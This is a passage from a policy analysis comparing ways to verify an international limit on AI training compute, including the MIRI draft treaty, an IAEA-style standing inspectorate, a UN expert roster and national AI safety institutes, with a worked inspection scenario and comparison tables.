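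Some places would need special arrangements. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status makes joining as a state difficult. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already works there under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States, and the draft proposes a similar arrangement.

MIRI published a short *Summary* (2026) of the draft in May. The draft acknowledges that the political will for it does not exist, and nothing the two presidents said in Shenzhen suggests this has changed.

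### A standing inspectorate

A permanent inspectorate would visit declared sites regularly, so a question from its staff would cause less offense than a challenge from a rival government. The usual model is the IAEA. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) distinguishes the IAEA's routine inspections, some at short notice, from special inspections, which the agency can request when its information is insufficient.

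Since 1997 many countries have also accepted an additional protocol that gives the agency access to more places. The agency normally gives 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for another building on a site its inspectors are already visiting. If it finds an inconsistency, it asks the state to explain before requesting access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. No other government has to make an accusation, though one may have supplied the information that raised the question.

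Special inspections have a worse record. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded one at two sites in North Korea, relying partly on American satellite images. North Korea refused and announced the next month that it would leave the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. This suggests that a standing inspectorate makes questions about declared sites easier to settle, but that a demand to enter an undeclared site can provoke a crisis whoever makes it.

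The MIRI draft also includes much of a standing inspectorate. American and Chinese inspectors would be present wherever a party trained a model with more than 10^22 operations, and both would have to approve the training in writing. Parties would update their lists of chips every 90 days and announce transfers two weeks ahead. An inspector who knew how much electricity and cooling a country's declared chips used might notice when a region used more than those chips could explain.

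Physical inspections would need the most staff of the options here. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers them possible today but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Governments could try them on a smaller problem first. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests checking that exported chips are where the buyer said they would be, through visits or live video tours directed by an auditor, and using the experience for later agreements. It rates visits as well established but invasive.

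China already accepts some foreign inspections. *Local detours on a narrow path* points out that the IAEA inspects there alongside Chinese nuclear regulators. Those inspections cover civilian plants that China has offered for the purpose, so they are weak evidence that it would open a military computing centre.

### Borrowed experts and laboratories

The UN could keep a list of AI experts whom the Secretary-General could send to a disputed site, as it does for chemical and biological weapons. No detailed proposal appears to have been published. Under the same rules as the existing mechanism, any UN member could report a suspected breach, and the Secretary-General would decide whether to send a team.

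The main advantage of the roster is that a small country could start an investigation without American or Chinese permission. But the host country could refuse to admit the investigators, and the host of an undeclared data centre is normally the country accused. A hidden training run also has no obvious victim who could invite the UN in, as Iran did in the 1980s. The roster would therefore be most useful in disputes where the affected country holds the evidence, such as those over a cyberattack or accident that one country blames on another's AI system.

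National AI safety and security institutes could play a role like that of the OPCW's designated laboratories. These institutes test advanced models for their own governments, and in November 2024 nine countries and the European Union formed a network of them, without China. There is no public sign of a draft agreement that gives them this role. Under a procedure modelled on the OPCW's, inspectors would collect logs, code or a copy of a model and give them to two institutes from countries outside the dispute. To qualify, an institute would have to find false entries that examiners had planted in a training record.

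Digital evidence is easier than soil to share among laboratories, because each can receive an exact copy and use a hash to check whether it has been changed. But a model's weights are themselves secret, and a laboratory that received them could run the model, whereas analysing a trace of nerve agent does not give a laboratory the means to produce it. Laboratory staff would therefore probably have to work in a sealed room at or near the site, and the accused state could dispute the arrangements for that room.

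### One dispute under three procedures

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes secret data centres as the most difficult challenge for an agreement that restricts research, so a suspected one is a fair test of the institutional options. Suppose that at 08:00 on Monday 1 March 2027 the United States accuses China of running an undeclared site with 10,000 chips. Both countries have accepted the limit of 10^24 operations. At the speed per chip assumed above, the site would reach that limit in 2.9 days.

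The private commission has no fixed timetable, so suppose it meets after ten days. The MIRI draft sets no deadline for the two-member Council's decision, so suppose the Council decides within 12 hours. Finally, suppose the standing inspectorate spends two days checking the American information before giving 24 hours' notice.

| | Private commission | MIRI draft | Standing inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|
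| When China is warned | Mon 1 March, 08:00 | Mon 1 March, 08:00 | Wed 3 March, 08:00 |
| Votes needed | None, but both must agree to any step | 2 of 2, including China's | None |
| Earliest access | After 11 March, if China offers it | Tue 2 March, 20:00 | Thu 4 March, 08:00 |
| Warning before access | At least 10 days | 36 hours | 24 hours |
| Share of a banned run possible in that time | More than three whole runs | 52% | 35% |
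| If China says no | The talks continue | No inspection | Inspectors report the refusal to the member states |
| Who learns the result | The two governments | The Council | Member states |

The MIRI procedure gives inspectors access soonest after an accusation, but only if China votes for its own inspection. The standing inspectorate takes longer overall but gives China the least warning, because China is unaware of the process for the first two days. Under the CWC's timetable, access could take until the evening of Saturday 6 March.

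If the United States first asked for an explanation, inspectors would reach the site later under the MIRI draft than under the CWC. China would have 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to answer it. With a Council decision 12 hours later and a further day's notice, inspectors would arrive at 20:00 on Sunday 7 March. By then the site could have completed two banned runs and sent the results elsewhere. Inspectors could still prove a breach, because the building would remain and an undeclared building full of chips is sufficient proof under the agreement.

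Suppose the hall is an ordinary cloud-computing centre that a Chinese official forgot to declare. The private commission would probably handle this best, since China could correct the mistake without anyone else hearing of it. A challenge inspection would establish the facts sooner but would turn a clerical error into an international incident.

### Five weaknesses

The table compares the options on five problems that recurred in the chemical and biological cases.

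| Option | Cost of accusing | Who can block it | Delay | Secrecy | Null result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private commission | Low | Either side | Weeks to years | Outsiders learn nothing | Either side can ask again |
| MIRI draft | High at first, lower if inspections become common | The United States or China | 24 hours after a vote with no deadline | Inspectors report only what bears on the agreement | Up to 19 more inspections that year |
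| Standing inspectorate | Low for declared sites | The accused, by refusing entry | 2 to 24 hours | Staff learn a lot about their hosts | One visit among many |
| UN roster | High, because the accuser goes to the UN | The Secretary-General or the host | Three days on paper, 151 in Syria | Every UN member gets the report | Hard to repeat |
| National institutes | None of their own | Whoever holds the files | Depends on who collects the files | Foreign experts handle secrets | Covers only the files supplied |

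The standing inspectorate rates best in most columns, largely because it allows questions to be asked without accusing anyone. It is weakest at undeclared sites, which its staff have no routine reason to visit. The private commission rates poorly in almost every column except the one on consequences for the accuser.

The options can also be combined. A government might raise a suspicion in a private commission, pass its evidence to a standing inspectorate if the answer was unsatisfactory, and have two neutral institutes examine what the inspectors collected. Each stage would add delay, so the accuser would need the right to skip the commission when it feared that evidence would disappear.

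### Reasons to expect better

Large AI sites are easier to find than a shed full of chemical shells. An accuser can name a site and support its inspection request with commercial satellite images, so it has less need to expose a spy. There may still be hiding places nobody has examined properly. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a state could build enough computing power under the sea to train an advanced model, and that researchers had not seriously studied whether others could detect it.

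An AI agreement might also begin with very few parties. Each of the CWC's 193 members can wait for another to make the accusation. Two rivals with their own agreement would not have that option. Each would also have a strong interest in keeping its own right to inspect, and therefore in honouring the other's.

The best evidence that rival states will use inspections that carry no accusation comes from the New START treaty of 2010. It allowed the United States and Russia to make 18 inspections a year each without alleging a violation. Together they made more than 300, and neither treated a visit as an insult. But the visits went to declared missile and bomber bases, so they don't show that rivals would use a challenge inspection of a secret site. The inspections also stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed as relations collapsed.

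The technical checks described above could also help, because if both sides had installed recording devices in advance, an inspector could ask about a particular mismatch in the records instead of alleging a secret programme. This would work only at declared sites, and most of the equipment is still experimental.

### Reasons to expect worse

Commercial and military secrets would be harder to protect, because a model that could be evidence of a breach might also be a company's most valuable product or part of a weapon. Koopmanschap and Barten treat checking compliance as a technical problem in their comparison of proposals, but they concede that legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes may obstruct it before technical limits do.

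*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear inspections depend on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent for detecting harm in advance. This is a strong objection to an agreement about how a model behaves, but a weaker one to a limit on chips, which inspectors can count.

Software is also easy to copy, so even after investigators establish a breach, nobody can be sure that the state has reversed it. The OPCW can watch a state destroy its chemical weapons and record the number. If an inquiry found that a state had trained a banned model, that state could delete the model in front of inspectors and keep a hidden copy.

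Technical change could make the agreement's limits obsolete. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, about 370 chips could do what 10,000 did before, and satellites would probably miss a site that small. The draft would ban research that reduces the computation needed. It would also let the head of its technical body change the limits immediately for 30 days, after which the Council would have to agree to keep the change. A state under investigation could use its veto to let a stricter limit lapse.

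Staff may also become less useful as witnesses. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* observes that a secret project now needs both experts and computers, but will need only computers once AI can do the research. Inspectors would then have fewer scientists to interview, and there would be fewer people who could report the project.

If an AI agreement began with only the United States and China, the two countries judging most disputes would also be the ones most likely to be accused. The CWC could give the decision to 41 governments, most of which had no stake in a particular case. Bringing other countries into an AI agreement as inspectors or council members would create a similar group, but it would require sharing secrets with more governments. The United States and China would also have to accept judgments by states that have no frontier AI of their own, which neither has shown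 any sign of wanting.
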